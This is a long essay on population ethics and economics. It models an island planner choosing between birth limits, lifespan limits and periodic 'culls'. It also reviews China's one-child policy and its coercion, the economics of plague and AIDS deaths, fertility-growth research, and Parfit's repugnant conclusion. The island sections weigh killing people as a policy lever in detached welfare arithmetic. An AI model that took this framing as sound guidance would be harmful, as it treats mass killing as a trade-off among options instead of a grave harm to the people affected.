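|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.00 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 164 | 4.44 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 269 | 3.26 | 1.18 |
| 75 | 442 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 724 | 1.35 | 0.30 |

Waiting 25 years lowers average welfare by only about 7%, from 1.61 to 1.49, even though the population grows by 64%, because average welfare changes little near its peak. Each further 25 years of waiting lowers it by more than the last, and after about 116 years the population passes 990 and life on the island is no longer worth living.

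Killing 64 people in year 25 returns the island's population to 100 but doesn't change how fast it grows, so 25 years later there are 164 people again. Four such culls over a century would kill 256 people. A birth limit that held the population at 100 would prevent 2 births a year, or 200 over the century. The culls kill more people than the limit would prevent from being born because many of the extra islanders have children before the next cull.

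### Steady limits and occasional culls

Each of these culls would greatly lower the lifetime average, but even the momentary average is higher under the steady limit if the islanders are equally happy. When the population swings between 100 and 164, welfare averages 1.57 over the 25 years, compared with 1.61 if it stays at 100. Culling to 78 and letting numbers recover to 128, so that the swing covers both sides of the peak, works better but still gives a slightly lower average of 1.60. Welfare per head falls on both sides of the peak, so any time spent away from 100 lowers the average.

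The loss is small, though, and the result could reverse if each correction did a fixed amount of harm. Suppose each islander loses 0.5 units of welfare to fear and disruption in every correction, whatever its size. That is about what they would normally enjoy in four months. Acting less often spreads this harm over more years but makes the swings wider.

| Time between corrections | Population swings between | Yearly loss from the swing | Yearly cost of correcting | Combined loss per person |
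|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 91 and 110 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 25 years | 78 and 128 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 50 years | 61 and 164 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

With this fixed loss of welfare, the best periodic policy is to correct about every 25 years. A steady birth limit beats it only if running the limit lowers each islander's welfare by less than 0.03 units a year, which is under 2%. A limit that people accept could easily meet that condition, but one that needs inspectors in every village might not.

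A sudden loss of resources can also favour a single large cull. If a flood ruined half the land, the best population in this model would fall to 50, and the 100 people living there would have a welfare of 1.39 each. A birth limit would take decades to bring the population down to 50, while a cull would restore the survivors' welfare to 1.61 at once. But if the land recovered five years later, 50 people would be too few to work it, and their welfare would drop back to 1.39. A planner who expects resources to vary therefore has some reason to leave the population alone unless the change looks permanent.

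If some islanders are happier than others, a cull of the least happy also raises the momentary average through the composition effect. Suppose half of the 164 islanders are 0.1 above the average and half are 0.1 below it. Killing 64 from the lower half would immediately raise the average by about 0.06, which could outweigh the loss from the swing. A planner who uses this measure could therefore still favour a cull in an unequal society, despite the flat peak.

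### Why birth limits act slowly and age the population

A limit of two children per couple isn't enough to hold a growing island population at 100, because a growing population is young. Suppose everyone lives to 75, and people have their children between the ages of 25 and 50. If the population grows by 2% a year, each generation is about 1.64 times as large as the one before it, so 100 islanders include roughly 50 young people under 25, 31 adults under 50, and 19 older people. The table shows how these three groups change under different rules, in the order young, adult and old.

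| Years since the rule began | Two children per couple | One child per couple | Total held at exactly 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 31, 19 (100) | 50, 31, 19 (100) | 50, 31, 19 (100) |
| 25 | 50, 50, 31 (131) | 25, 50, 31 (106) | 19, 50, 31 (100) |
| 50 | 50, 50, 50 (150) | 13, 25, 50 (88) | 31, 19, 50 (100) |
| 75 | 50, 50, 50 (150) | 6, 13, 25 (44) | 50, 31, 19 (100) |

With two children per couple, the population keeps growing for another 50 years and settles at 150, because the 50 young people already alive grow up and replace a much smaller generation of old people. Demographers call this population momentum. With one child per couple, the total hardly rises and then collapses. Holding the total at exactly 100 is difficult because couples would have to average fewer than one child in the first 25 years but more than three in the next 25, and the bulge of people born before the rule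 would keep cycling through the age groups.

The one-child rule looks best at first because, after 25 years, 47% of the islanders are adults, up from 31%, and they have few children to support. But after 50 years that large generation has grown old. Only 28% of the islanders are then adults, and each has two old people to support. The earlier model doesn't capture this because it assumes that everybody works equally well. It does show that the planner would lose little by choosing the gentler rule, since average welfare at 150 people is 1.53, which is 0.08 below the peak.

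Killing the same share of every age group would reduce the population immediately and leave its age structure unchanged, but it would harm those killed.

### Limiting how long people live

The planner could also make room by limiting how long people live, either by killing them at a certain age or by refusing to treat them after it. This does little to stop growth, because people past childbearing age don't add to future births. If the planner killed all 19 old islanders, the population would fall to 81, but growing at 2% a year, it would be back at 100 in less than 11 years.

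Even when the island's population isn't growing, each person who lives longer takes a place that a child could have had. Suppose there are 100 places for 240 years, and every year of life is worth 1. The planner could fill them with 300 lives of 80 years or 200 lives of 120 years. As with the long-lived and short-lived islands earlier, the total (24,000) and the momentary average (1) are the same either way, but the lifetime average is 120 with the longer lives and 80 with the shorter ones.

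The three measures differ more if old age is less enjoyable, for example if each year after 80 is worth half as much as each earlier year.

| | 300 lives of 80 years | 200 lives of 120 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Momentary average | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Lifetime average | 80 | 100 |

Now both the total view and the momentary average favour a limit at 80, because a child would gain more welfare from the place than an old person does. The lifetime average still favours the longer lives, and would do so as long as the extra years were good at all.

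Longer lives would mean fewer births, especially at first. If everybody's life suddenly became 40 years longer, nobody would die for 40 years, and a full island with room for 100 people could have no births in that time. To avoid this, the planner would have to lengthen lives gradually or let the population exceed 100 for a while. Once the population had adjusted, couples could again have two children each, since that keeps a population steady however long people live.

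### Boulding's birth licences

A rule that limits every couple to the same number of children doesn't allow for some people wanting more than others. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed an alternative. According to MAHB, a Stanford group concerned with environmental limits, everyone would receive an equal and limited right to have children, and people who wanted more could buy rights from people willing to have fewer.

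In a hypothetical population of 50 couples, each couple receives two licences. Ten couples want one child, ten want three and the rest want two. A flat limit of two would stop ten couples from having a third child, and only 90 children would be born. If couples can trade licences, they all have the number of children they want and 100 children are born, as many as the planner allowed. The planner could also issue 95 licences to shrink the next generation slightly, whereas a flat limit can only drop from two children per couple to one.

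The philosopher Patrick Suppes supported a version with one birthright per person, so that a couple could have two children without buying another birthright. This seems fairer than a flat limit for people who want an unusual number of children, but less fair for people with little money. A rich couple who only mildly want a third child may outbid a poor couple who badly want one. The planner must still punish couples who have a child without a birthright, and any fine large enough to deter them also makes the child poorer.

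No government has adopted the scheme. MAHB notes that much milder measures, such as better education, contraception and higher status for women, have been enough to lower birth rates in dozens of countries. Suppes compared his proposal with China's one-child rule. He thought officials had enforced that rule mostly through social pressure, with some exceptions, but the historical record does not support such a mild description.

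### Song Jian's optimum population

China's government made by far the largest real attempt to raise income per head by having fewer people, limiting births for about 45 years. According to Patricia Thornton's *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* (2026), a group of leading scientists announced in 1979 that China would have to keep its population within 1.2 billion to meet Deng Xiaoping's goal of $1,000 per head by 2000. On the simplest reading, this divides a fixed output by the number of people, as some of the world estimates discussed earlier do. An output of $1.2 trillion gives 1.2 billion people $1,000 each, but would give 1.4 billion people only $857.

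Song Jian, a missile engineer, made more elaborate calculations. His team used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, and computers that few Chinese demographers had access to. They estimated the best stable population for China a hundred years ahead, given assumptions about economic development, natural resources and ecological balance, then worked backwards to the birth policy needed from 1980. The team concluded that the best population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, according to Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. China already had nearly a billion people, so only a rule close to one child per couple would reach that size in time.

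Song also forecast that without limits, China's population would exceed 1.4 billion by 2000 and reach 4 billion by 2050, according to China Daily's admiring profile *Song Jian* (2011). Those figures are roughly what 2% annual growth would have produced from the 1977 population of 950 million. But growth was already slowing. Chinese women had almost six children each in 1970, and 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

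The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied Song's role closely, argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that he arbitrarily modified work by the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. In 2010 she told the American radio programme Marketplace that Song used the same formulas for people as for missiles and changed only the inputs. China had no reliable population data at the time, and many rural families found having just one child unthinkable.

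But Song's projections came too late to have started the policy. In *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, the Chinese demographer Liang Zhongtang (梁中堂, 2009) traces the policy to June 1978, when officials under Vice-Premier Chen Muhua were looking for a way to bring population growth below 1% a year within three years. In January 1979 the officials called for economic penalties for second births. Newspapers first reported the results of Song's team in February 1980, by which time, Liang writes, the policy was like an arrow that had already left the bow. Liang also finds no official document from before February 1980 that connects the one-child rule with the target of 1.2 billion.

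Whyte and colleagues likewise find that the leaders were considering a one-child rule in 1978, mainly because they wanted faster growth in income per head. Song's optimum therefore seems to have justified a decision that politicians had already largely made, though it may well have made them less willing to compromise.

The target didn't require such a strict rule. According to Liang, forecasts based on the 1982 census put the population in 2000 at only 1.06 billion if everyone had one child, so farmers could have had two without pushing it past the target of 1.2 billion. The demographers John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh also calculated in 1985 that a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births could keep China below 1.2 billion. The official count in 2000 was about 1.26 billion, above the target largely because so many rural families had more children than the law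 allowed.

### Rules and coercion

China's compulsory limits began a decade before the one-child rule, with the "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s. Rural women were supposed to wait until 23 to marry and rural men until 25, and city couples had to wait longer. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have at most two children in the cities and three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles, as Whyte and colleagues describe. They pressed women with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions, and threatened to deny the baby the household registration needed for food rations and schooling.

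At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility between 1970 and the 2010s took place during the 1970s. The Communist Party announced the one-child rule nationally in an open letter to its members in September 1980. The rule was much harsher than the policies of the 1970s but at first did little to lower fertility. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Yet fertility dipped in 1980, rebounded, and fluctuated for most of the decade.

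This was partly because officials concentrated on the number of children and neglected the timing of births. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years after 1980, which brought births forward. The government was also breaking up the collective farms, and Thornton quotes a complaint in a 1982 directive that farmers wanted more children, especially boys, to work the land and to qualify for a larger share of it.

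In 1984 the government relaxed its limit slightly and began to allow a second child in most rural areas if the first was a girl. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had only one child if everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s. Liang reports that officials took away farmers' cattle, tore down their houses and marched people in groups to be sterilised. The usual fine for an unauthorised birth was two to seven years' income, compared with two to seven months' income in Vietnam, which had a two-child rule.

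Enforcement became more effective after 1991, when local officials could lose a promotion or their job for missing a birth target, even if the local economy was doing well. By 2005 the system employed more than 500,000 administrators and professional staff, as well as 1.2 million local officials in villages and neighbourhoods. A steady birth limit can be expensive to run, though the harm to people surely mattered far more than the wages. Thornton describes interviews with 63 women from rural Fujian who grew up in the 1990s, many of whom were afraid that officials would catch them, lock them up and separate them from their parents.

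### How many births the limits prevented

Chinese officials have often said that the policy prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on a government study from the late 1990s, which extended the slow fall in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 in a straight line. The study counted the whole gap between that projection and actual births as births prevented by the limits, a total of 338 million between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised this to 400 million and attributed it to the one-child rule alone.

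Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They compare China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits. By 1998 the average in those countries was 22 births per thousand people, while China would still have had 28 on the straight-line projection. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, which would probably have lowered its birth rate even more.

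Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, challenged the critics using the same 16 countries. He pointed out that nobody had used them to estimate how large China's population would have been without the restrictions. He estimated that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015, and he attributed 400 million of that difference to the one-child programme. Using Vietnam as the comparison reduced the overall estimate to 360 million. He also argued that China reached very low fertility two or three decades earlier than one would expect from its income.

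Goodkind's case for the whole campaign since 1970 is fairly strong, because it uses a comparison that his opponents chose. His figure for the one-child period is much weaker. Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) reports that the figure assumes fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.0 in 1980. That might be reasonable if the alternative were to abolish all limits overnight, but Chinese demographers at the time were proposing to keep the two-child limit. Compared with that proposal, the one-child rule prevented far fewer births, about 100 million according to some of Goodkind's critics.

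Goodkind expects all his estimates to double by 2060, mostly through population momentum, because people who were never born would have had children and grandchildren. The same compounding makes a birth limit hard to reverse.

### From limiting births to paying for them

The government was slow to notice that it had gone too far, partly because its rules led parents and local officials to hide unauthorised births. So when the 2000 census showed only 1.22 children per woman, the leaders assumed that it had missed many births. Demographers appealed to the government to relax the rule in 2004 and again in 2009. The 2010 census then confirmed that fertility was below 1.4, and one analysis of it suggested that more than 20 million girls were missing, largely because parents who could have only one or two children had made sure they had a son.

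China announced in 2015 that every couple could have two children, and in 2021 raised the limit to three. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) reports that births rose to 18.5 million in 2016, then fell almost every year, to 7.92 million in 2025. Deaths that year totalled 11.31 million, so the population shrank to about 1.405 billion.

The country is also ageing much as the one-child island did. At the end of 2025, people aged 65 or over made up 15.9% of the population and children up to 15 made up 16.4%, according to Yicai's *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (第一财经, 2026). Two only children who marry and have one child may have four ageing parents to look after. Chinese researchers expect 35% to 40% of urban families to fit this pattern over the next fifteen years.

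The United Nations estimated in 2024 that China's population would fall to 633 million by 2100, according to DT Next's *China's population shrinks to historic low as demographic slide continues*. That is below the 700 million that Song's team thought best, and the government is now trying to prevent it. A population that has just shrunk to 700 million has far more old people than one that has stayed that size for generations, so reaching Song's number would not by itself create the conditions he had in mind.

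Since 2025 the government has paid families 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three and made the final year of kindergarten free. By August, families had received the 2026 payment for more than 25 million young children, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Officials also plan to provide more affordable childcare near people's homes and workplaces. But raising a child to age 17 cost about 538,000 yuan by one estimate for 2024, and three years of the subsidy cover only 2% of that.

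Thornton argues that the Chinese state is far better at forbidding births than at providing what parents need. It enforced quotas, permits and fines through officials it could promote or dismiss. But a higher birth rate depends on employers who don't want to pay for maternity leave, local governments that are short of money, and couples who grew up in small families and expect to spend heavily on one child's education.

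## Evidence on whether fewer people live better

On the island, each person consumes more when the population falls from 200 to 100, but only because we chose an output formula with that result. A planner for a real country needs evidence that people live better when there are fewer of them. Economists have studied how people fared after plague, AIDS, war and lower birth rates shrank populations or slowed their growth.

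### Wages after the Black Death

The Black Death of 1348–50 killed between a third and a half of the people in England but left the fields and most of the buildings. Later outbreaks of plague kept the population low for more than a century. The economic historian Gregory Clark has estimated English wages from 1209 onwards. In his figures, a labourer's daily pay, adjusted for prices, roughly doubled between the early fourteenth century and the middle of the fifteenth, and labourers did not regularly earn as much again until the nineteenth century.

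Most people who lived through the plague saw little of this gain. Prices rose along with pay at first, and Parliament tried to hold pay at its old level, so real wages hardly improved for about 25 years. Daily pay may also exaggerate the gain. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who studied workers on yearly contracts, argue that historians have overestimated how many days a year medieval labourers worked. Landlords lost rent as labourers gained pay, so average income rose by less than wages did.

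Wages could rise this much because most people farmed and the amount of land was fixed. Suppose a share s of output depends on land, and the rest depends on people and the machines and buildings they make, which a smaller workforce makes fewer of. In the standard formula, halving the population multiplies output per head by 2ˢ. If s is one half, as it might be in a farming society, each survivor produces 41% more. If s is 5%, the gain is only 3.5%.

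English history fits this fairly well. Clark finds that until about 1640, real wages fell when the population grew and rose when it shrank, but after that the two moved in opposite directions less reliably. Robert Allen compared wages across European cities and found that labourers in much of Europe were well paid in the fifteenth century, but that their real wages fell as the population recovered. London and the cities of the Low Countries were the main exceptions. They grew quickly through trade and manufacturing, and their wages held up much better.

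Even doubling the survivors' consumption does not always outweigh the deaths. On the island's logarithmic welfare curve, it adds 0.69 units of welfare a year for each survivor. If half the population dies, there is one victim for every survivor, so the survivors gain more than the victims lose only if the victims' welfare was below 0.69 units a year, meaning they consumed less than twice the neutral level. Some medieval labourers may have been that poor. The case for fewer people is therefore strongest in very poor farming societies, where few people now live.

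### Young's projection for South Africa

The economist Alwyn Young made a modern version of the argument in *The Gift of the Dying* (2005), which projected the effect of AIDS on living standards in South Africa. He expected orphaned children to get less schooling and so earn less as adults. But he also expected people to have fewer children, partly because they would avoid unprotected sex and partly because a shortage of workers would make women's time more valuable. Young concluded that the fall in births would outweigh the lost earnings even on his most pessimistic assumptions about schooling, and that later generations would be able to consume more per head.

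In his model, the population shares a stock of capital, such as machines and buildings:

capital per head next year = (capital per head left after wear + new saving per head) / (1 + population growth)

Slower population growth leaves more capital for each person. Young assumed that 6% of capital wears out each year, that people save 17.5% of output, that labour earns 62% of it, and that technology does not improve. With those values, cutting population growth from 2% a year to 1% eventually raises income per head by about 8.5%.

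The projection therefore depended on how strongly AIDS reduced births. Young used a 1998 survey in which 7,276 South African women aged 25 or older reported every pregnancy since the age of 12. He matched each year of their lives since 1961 with the rate of HIV infection in their age group. His estimate implied that fertility would be 80% lower if everyone were infected and about 28% lower at an infection rate of 20%.

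Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2010), in *HIV and Fertility Revisited*, found a serious problem with this match. South Africa has no figures on HIV infection from before 1990, so Young entered zero for all earlier years, which made up 66% of his observations. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan repeated the analysis with similar data and different starting years.

| Years included | Estimated effect of HIV on fertility | Fertility at 20% infection |
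|---|---|---|
| 1961–1998 | −1.36 | 24% lower |
| 1986–1998 | About 0 | About the same |
| 1990–1998 | +1.64 | 39% higher |

The zeros created a false trend. Young's method removes steady changes over time from infection and fertility, then looks for a link between what remains. After that adjustment, a series that stays at zero for decades and then jumps appears to fall before the jump. Adjusted fertility rose over those years, so the two seem to move in opposite directions, although nobody had measured infection at the time. When Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan put their own positive estimate into Young's model, income per head fell below the path it would have followed without AIDS.

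The positive estimate is not very believable either, since it implies that fertility would be about five times as high if everyone had HIV. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan warn that this link could also be spurious, because adjusted fertility was already rising before 1990. They draw no general conclusion from it.

Better evidence comes from surveys that tested women for HIV. Juhn, Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan, in *HIV and Fertility in Africa*, found that infected women had significantly fewer children, but that uninfected women had about as many children where HIV was common as elsewhere. Their data covered thirteen countries, and Jane Fortson (2009) reached the same conclusion with data from twelve. Kalemli-Ozcan, in *AIDS, Reversal of the Demographic Transition and Economic Development*, compared whole countries and regions. Those with more HIV had higher fertility, but changes in HIV over time mostly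 had no clear effect. Young argued again in 2007, using data from many African countries, that the epidemic was lowering fertility. The surveys that tested women seem more convincing, because they separate the effect of the illness from uninfected people's response to the epidemic, and Young's projection depended on that response being large.

Even if Young had been right about births, consumption per head would still leave out what the dead lost, just as the momentary average does. Jamison, Sachs and Wang, in *The Effect of the AIDS Epidemic on Economic Welfare in Sub-Saharan Africa*, therefore used a broader measure that includes changes in death rates, valued by what societies appear willing to pay to reduce those rates. With the same forecast of income, an epidemic can count as a gain on Young's measure and a large loss on theirs.

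### Births, war deaths and economic growth

More recent evidence better supports the planner's case for birth limits. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth between 1970 and 2020. In countries with one fewer birth a year per 100 people, output per working-age adult rose by about 27% more over the fifty years. Total output was about the same, so the higher output per adult seems to have offset the smaller number of adults. The paper also cites an earlier study by Li and Zhang, which found that Chinese provinces with larger Han majorities, which the one-child policy affected most, grew faster between 1978 and 1998.

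Acemoglu and colleagues think this happened because firms short of young workers invest in machines to do the work instead. Countries with lower birth rates registered more patents for labour-saving technology and shifted their exports towards high-tech goods. This differs from what happened after the Black Death, when the survivors had more land each. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, people can gain from a smaller workforce even where land hardly matters.

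They used deaths in the Second World War to test whether the gain came from having fewer people or fewer young people. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, countries that lost more soldiers went on to have higher incomes per head, and those that lost more civilians had lower ones. Places where many civilians died often also lost homes and factories, which may explain part of the difference.

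Killing the same share of every age group would resemble the civilian deaths, so on this evidence it would probably leave the survivors poorer. A birth limit makes young workers scarce, and that scarcity seems to have raised output. The planner could also make them scarce by killing people in their twenties, but each victim would lose perhaps fifty years of life.

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts much of this. He notes that the result across countries stops being statistically significant once the researchers control for education, urbanisation and region. The estimate also shrinks as they add more controls, which suggests that unmeasured factors, such as the quality of a country's institutions, could explain the rest. He also disputes the claim that total output did not suffer. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that one extra birth per 100 people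 could be associated with anything from about 23% less total output to 28% more.

Smith would also prefer to see income per head, since retired people and children live on what working-age adults produce. If output per working-age adult rises by 27% but the working-age share of the population falls from 60% to 47%, income per head does not change. As on the one-child island, a low birth rate helps at first and becomes a burden later, so the measured effect depends a lot on when someone measures it.

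Past declines in birth rates are also a limited guide to the effects of much lower ones. The world had 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025, but South Korea now has only 0.46. Smith cites a 2025 study by Hayashi in which countries with fertility above replacement gained from having fewer births and countries already below it lost. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Hayashi's result depends on the exact sample and method. Even if Acemoglu and colleagues' own result holds for the past, no country has yet lived with fertility as low as South Korea's for two or three generations.

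### Ideas and the size of the population

A larger population can also benefit each of its members by producing more ideas. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, compares a hammer with a song. Each person who wants a hammer needs a new one, but once a band has recorded a song, everyone can listen to it at almost no extra cost. The same is true of vaccines, software and better ways of running a government. Ord calls these information goods, and their value rises with the number of people who can use them.

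Doubling the population would probably not double the value of what people create, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and nobody has time to hear all the good songs. Ord replies that people could work less instead. If the population doubled, the same share of people could work on information goods, such as research and music, for 20 hours a week instead of 40, and the world would still get as many new ideas as before. A larger audience would also make it worthwhile to write books and music for tastes that too few people share now.

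Charles Jones worked out what this means for a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?*. In many models of growth, living standards rise because people discover things, and the number of discoveries depends on how many people there are. Suppose that discoveries now raise living standards by a rate g each year, and that the population shrinks by a rate η each year. In the simplest version, progress slows in step with the population, so living standards approach a ceiling:

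final living standards = today's living standards × e^(g/η)

If both rates are 1% a year, living standards level off at about 2.7 times today's level. If discoveries also become harder to make, so that each doubling of knowledge makes the same percentage gain eight times as difficult, they level off at about 1.6 times today's level. With a constant population, there is no limit in either case.

In Jones's model, living standards stagnate as the population vanishes, but they don't fall. Someone who cares only about average welfare could therefore accept the shrinking population and object only that living standards stop improving. The model may be too optimistic about the final stage, though, because it assumes that a few thousand people could keep using everything that billions had learned. Jones also finds that if governments wait too long to act, even the best available policy may leave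 the population shrinking.

We can compare this loss with the gain from sharing land among fewer people. Suppose the population were half as large, so each person had twice as much land, but yearly progress fell from 1% to 0.5%.

| Share of output that depends on land and other fixed resources | Immediate gain per head from halving the population | Years until slower progress cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
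| 50% | 41% | 69 |
| 20% | 15% | 28 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 7 |

After that, people are worse off than they would have been with the larger population, and the gap keeps widening. Medieval farmers avoided this because technology was improving so slowly that they had little progress to lose. A modern planner would expect this reversal within a generation or so, unless output depends on nature much more than market prices reflect. Partha Dasgupta thinks it does, because nobody pays for most of what forests, soils and oceans provide.

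The figures in the table apply if the whole world's population shrinks. If only one small country's population did, its people would have more land each and could still use everyone else's ideas. The average in that country might well go up, even though the world would be poorer if every country did the same. It is therefore hard to measure the loss of ideas by comparing countries, as Acemoglu and colleagues do, because a country with few births can copy inventions from a country with many. Smith mentions Michael Kremer's finding that regions with faster population growth also had faster technological progress.

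AI could weaken this argument, since it may produce ideas without a large population. The Globe Post suggests that advances in computing could make research productive enough to avoid the outcome Jones describes. Suppose AI did half of all research, and would do the same amount regardless of population size. Halving the population would then reduce progress from 1% to 0.75%, and each gain in the table would last twice as long. If AI did all the research, a smaller population would no longer mean fewer discoveries, and an averager would have one less reason to want a large population.

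Some benefits of scale would remain. Ord's point about audiences applies whoever writes the songs, and Smith adds that people are customers as well as workers, so firms have less reason to invest in new products when there are fewer people to buy them. Smith allows, however, that if AI keeps improving rapidly, a shortage of workers may be the least important concern.

Ord's other reason for wanting more people is that their lives would be good for them. Campaigners often speak of reducing the population by a billion. Ord points out that fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland, and asks whether the world would have lost anything if those islands had always been empty. This argument supports a larger population on the total view, but it does not show that average welfare would be higher.

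Ord also questions what people mean when they call the planet full. Many supposed limits are soft, applying only if people go on living as they do now. For example, the world has little spare farmland partly because people in rich countries eat so much meat. The hard limit, the number of people farmers could feed if everyone used the land as efficiently as possible, is much higher. Ord says that even two people would be too many if the stronger one demanded everything, though few of us would call that overpopulation. If people are short of food, a planner should therefore ask who is eating what before deciding that there are too many people.

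### How much population matters for the climate

Climate economists have studied the choice between average and total welfare with models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In 2017, Scovronick and colleagues used one of these models to compare the United Nations' high and low population forecasts. When they used total welfare, the estimated harm from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2025 was 85% higher under the high forecast than under the low one, because the same warming would hurt more people. When they used average welfare, it was only 5% higher.

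Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, argue that the average and total views may still recommend the same policy. If ending emissions completely is best on both views, it makes no practical difference that the total view counts the harm as much greater. They illustrate this with an invented graph in which cutting emissions by 90% instead of 100% is slightly worse on the average view and much worse on the total view. They add that the disagreement would matter if a government had to accept a cut of less than 100% in exchange for something else, such as better healthcare.

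Arrhenius and colleagues also describe a programme that improves education and social status for young women in poor countries. The women live better, and some choose to have fewer children. The paper supposes that this makes climate change less of a threat, so that the additional people who live good lives in later centuries outnumber those not born in this one. Average and total welfare would then both rise. The effects on the women are plausible and are a good reason to fund the programme. But on the total view, the argument depends on the gain in later lives, which is much harder to believe if it has to come from the effect of fewer births on the climate.

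That effect is small, as a rough calculation shows. About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose 10% fewer were born each year from now on, and each missing person would have emitted 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from birth. After 25 years there would be about 325 million fewer people, and total emissions over that time would be about 20 billion tonnes lower, which is roughly what the world now emits in six months. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so the fall in births would have prevented about 0.01°C of warming.

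The effect would grow later, because the people who were never born would have no children, but by then each person should be emitting much less. Budolfson, Geruso and Kuruc also found that the effect on warming would be small, for the same reason. A cull would reduce emissions sooner than a birth limit, but replacing coal power stations would too.

### A population that is likely to shrink

Demographers now expect the world's population to stop growing, whereas the planner worried that the island would fill up. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) reports that the UN now forecasts 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than it expected in 2013.

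Women worldwide had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the figure has fallen to about 2.2 or lower, 红星新闻 reports. That rate is probably below replacement for the world, because replacement requires slightly more than 2.1 children per woman in countries where more people die young. The populations of 64 countries and territories had already peaked by 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

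Even before the peak, crowding should lower living standards less than the planner fears. The UN expects the population to grow by about a quarter, from 8.2 billion to 10.3 billion. If 5% to 20% of output depends on fixed resources, this would reduce output per head by a total of about 1% to 4% over sixty years. Progress of 1% a year would make up for that in less than five years. But this is an average, and in some places the land is already under strain. Africa's population will keep growing after most other continents have peaked, and a family there that has to divide a small farm among four children is much closer to the medieval case than to the modern one.

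How much the population shrinks after its peak depends on how low fertility goes. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, calculates that about 40% of the population remains after a century if women have 1.56 children each, and about 3.5% if they have 0.75. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, give best guesses of about 1 child per woman for East Asia, 1.2 for Latin America and 1.5 for northern Europe, with perhaps 1.8 in very religious societies. They add that AI could change all of this and that nobody really knows what will happen.

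The longest recent projection, by the demographer Samir KC, runs to 2300. In its central scenario, the world's population peaks around 2080, falls by only 2.4% by 2100, and then falls by a further 58% over the next two centuries, to 4.2 billion (IIASA, *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?*, 2026). That is about half of today's population and not far above Dasgupta's figure of 3.3 billion. KC's other scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people.

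The range is so wide because small differences in fertility compound over generations. In KC's central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children on average. At an average of 2, a population would keep about 70% of its size after seven generations, or roughly two centuries, but at 1.5 it would keep less than 10%. No birth limit is precise enough to control which of these outcomes occurs, and one imposed now might push population size in the wrong direction for most of the time it was in force.

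The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that people should want the population to level off instead of continuing to shrink. They think depopulation would come too late to help much with climate change, and that a smaller population would make less progress against poverty and disease. They also value the additional good lives that a larger population would contain, though someone who cares only about average welfare need not. They reject coercion as a way to raise births.

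Their argument about progress should worry a planner who cares only about average welfare. If fewer people means fewer ideas, the best policy for average welfare may be to make it easier for people to have the children they want, which is nearly the opposite of the island planner's idea. If AI comes to supply most of the ideas, this argument becomes much weaker, and average welfare might be highest with far fewer people than are alive today. But on current trends, the population would fall that far without birth limits or killing.

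## What the total view recommends with the same resources

An averager doesn't mind if the world's population shrinks, provided the people who remain live well, but a totaller thinks the world is worse for every good life that nobody gets to live. This is why the total-view planner wanted 390 people on the island instead of 100. Critics argue that the same concern for numbers leads to a conclusion almost nobody can believe.

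### Muzak and potatoes

Parfit compares ten billion people who all live very well with a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody in the larger population suffers, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If the ten billion have a welfare of 100 each, just over a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each would be better on the total view, which is known as the repugnant conclusion.

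Parfit thought the Repugnant Conclusion was a fairer test than Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary being who gains so much from every resource that utilitarians would have to give it everything. We can imagine a dull life and then a great many of them, but we cannot imagine a life millions of times better than our own.

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit reached a similar result without relying on total welfare. Suppose 100 people live on one side of an ocean that nobody has crossed.

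| Outcome | Welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extra people | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
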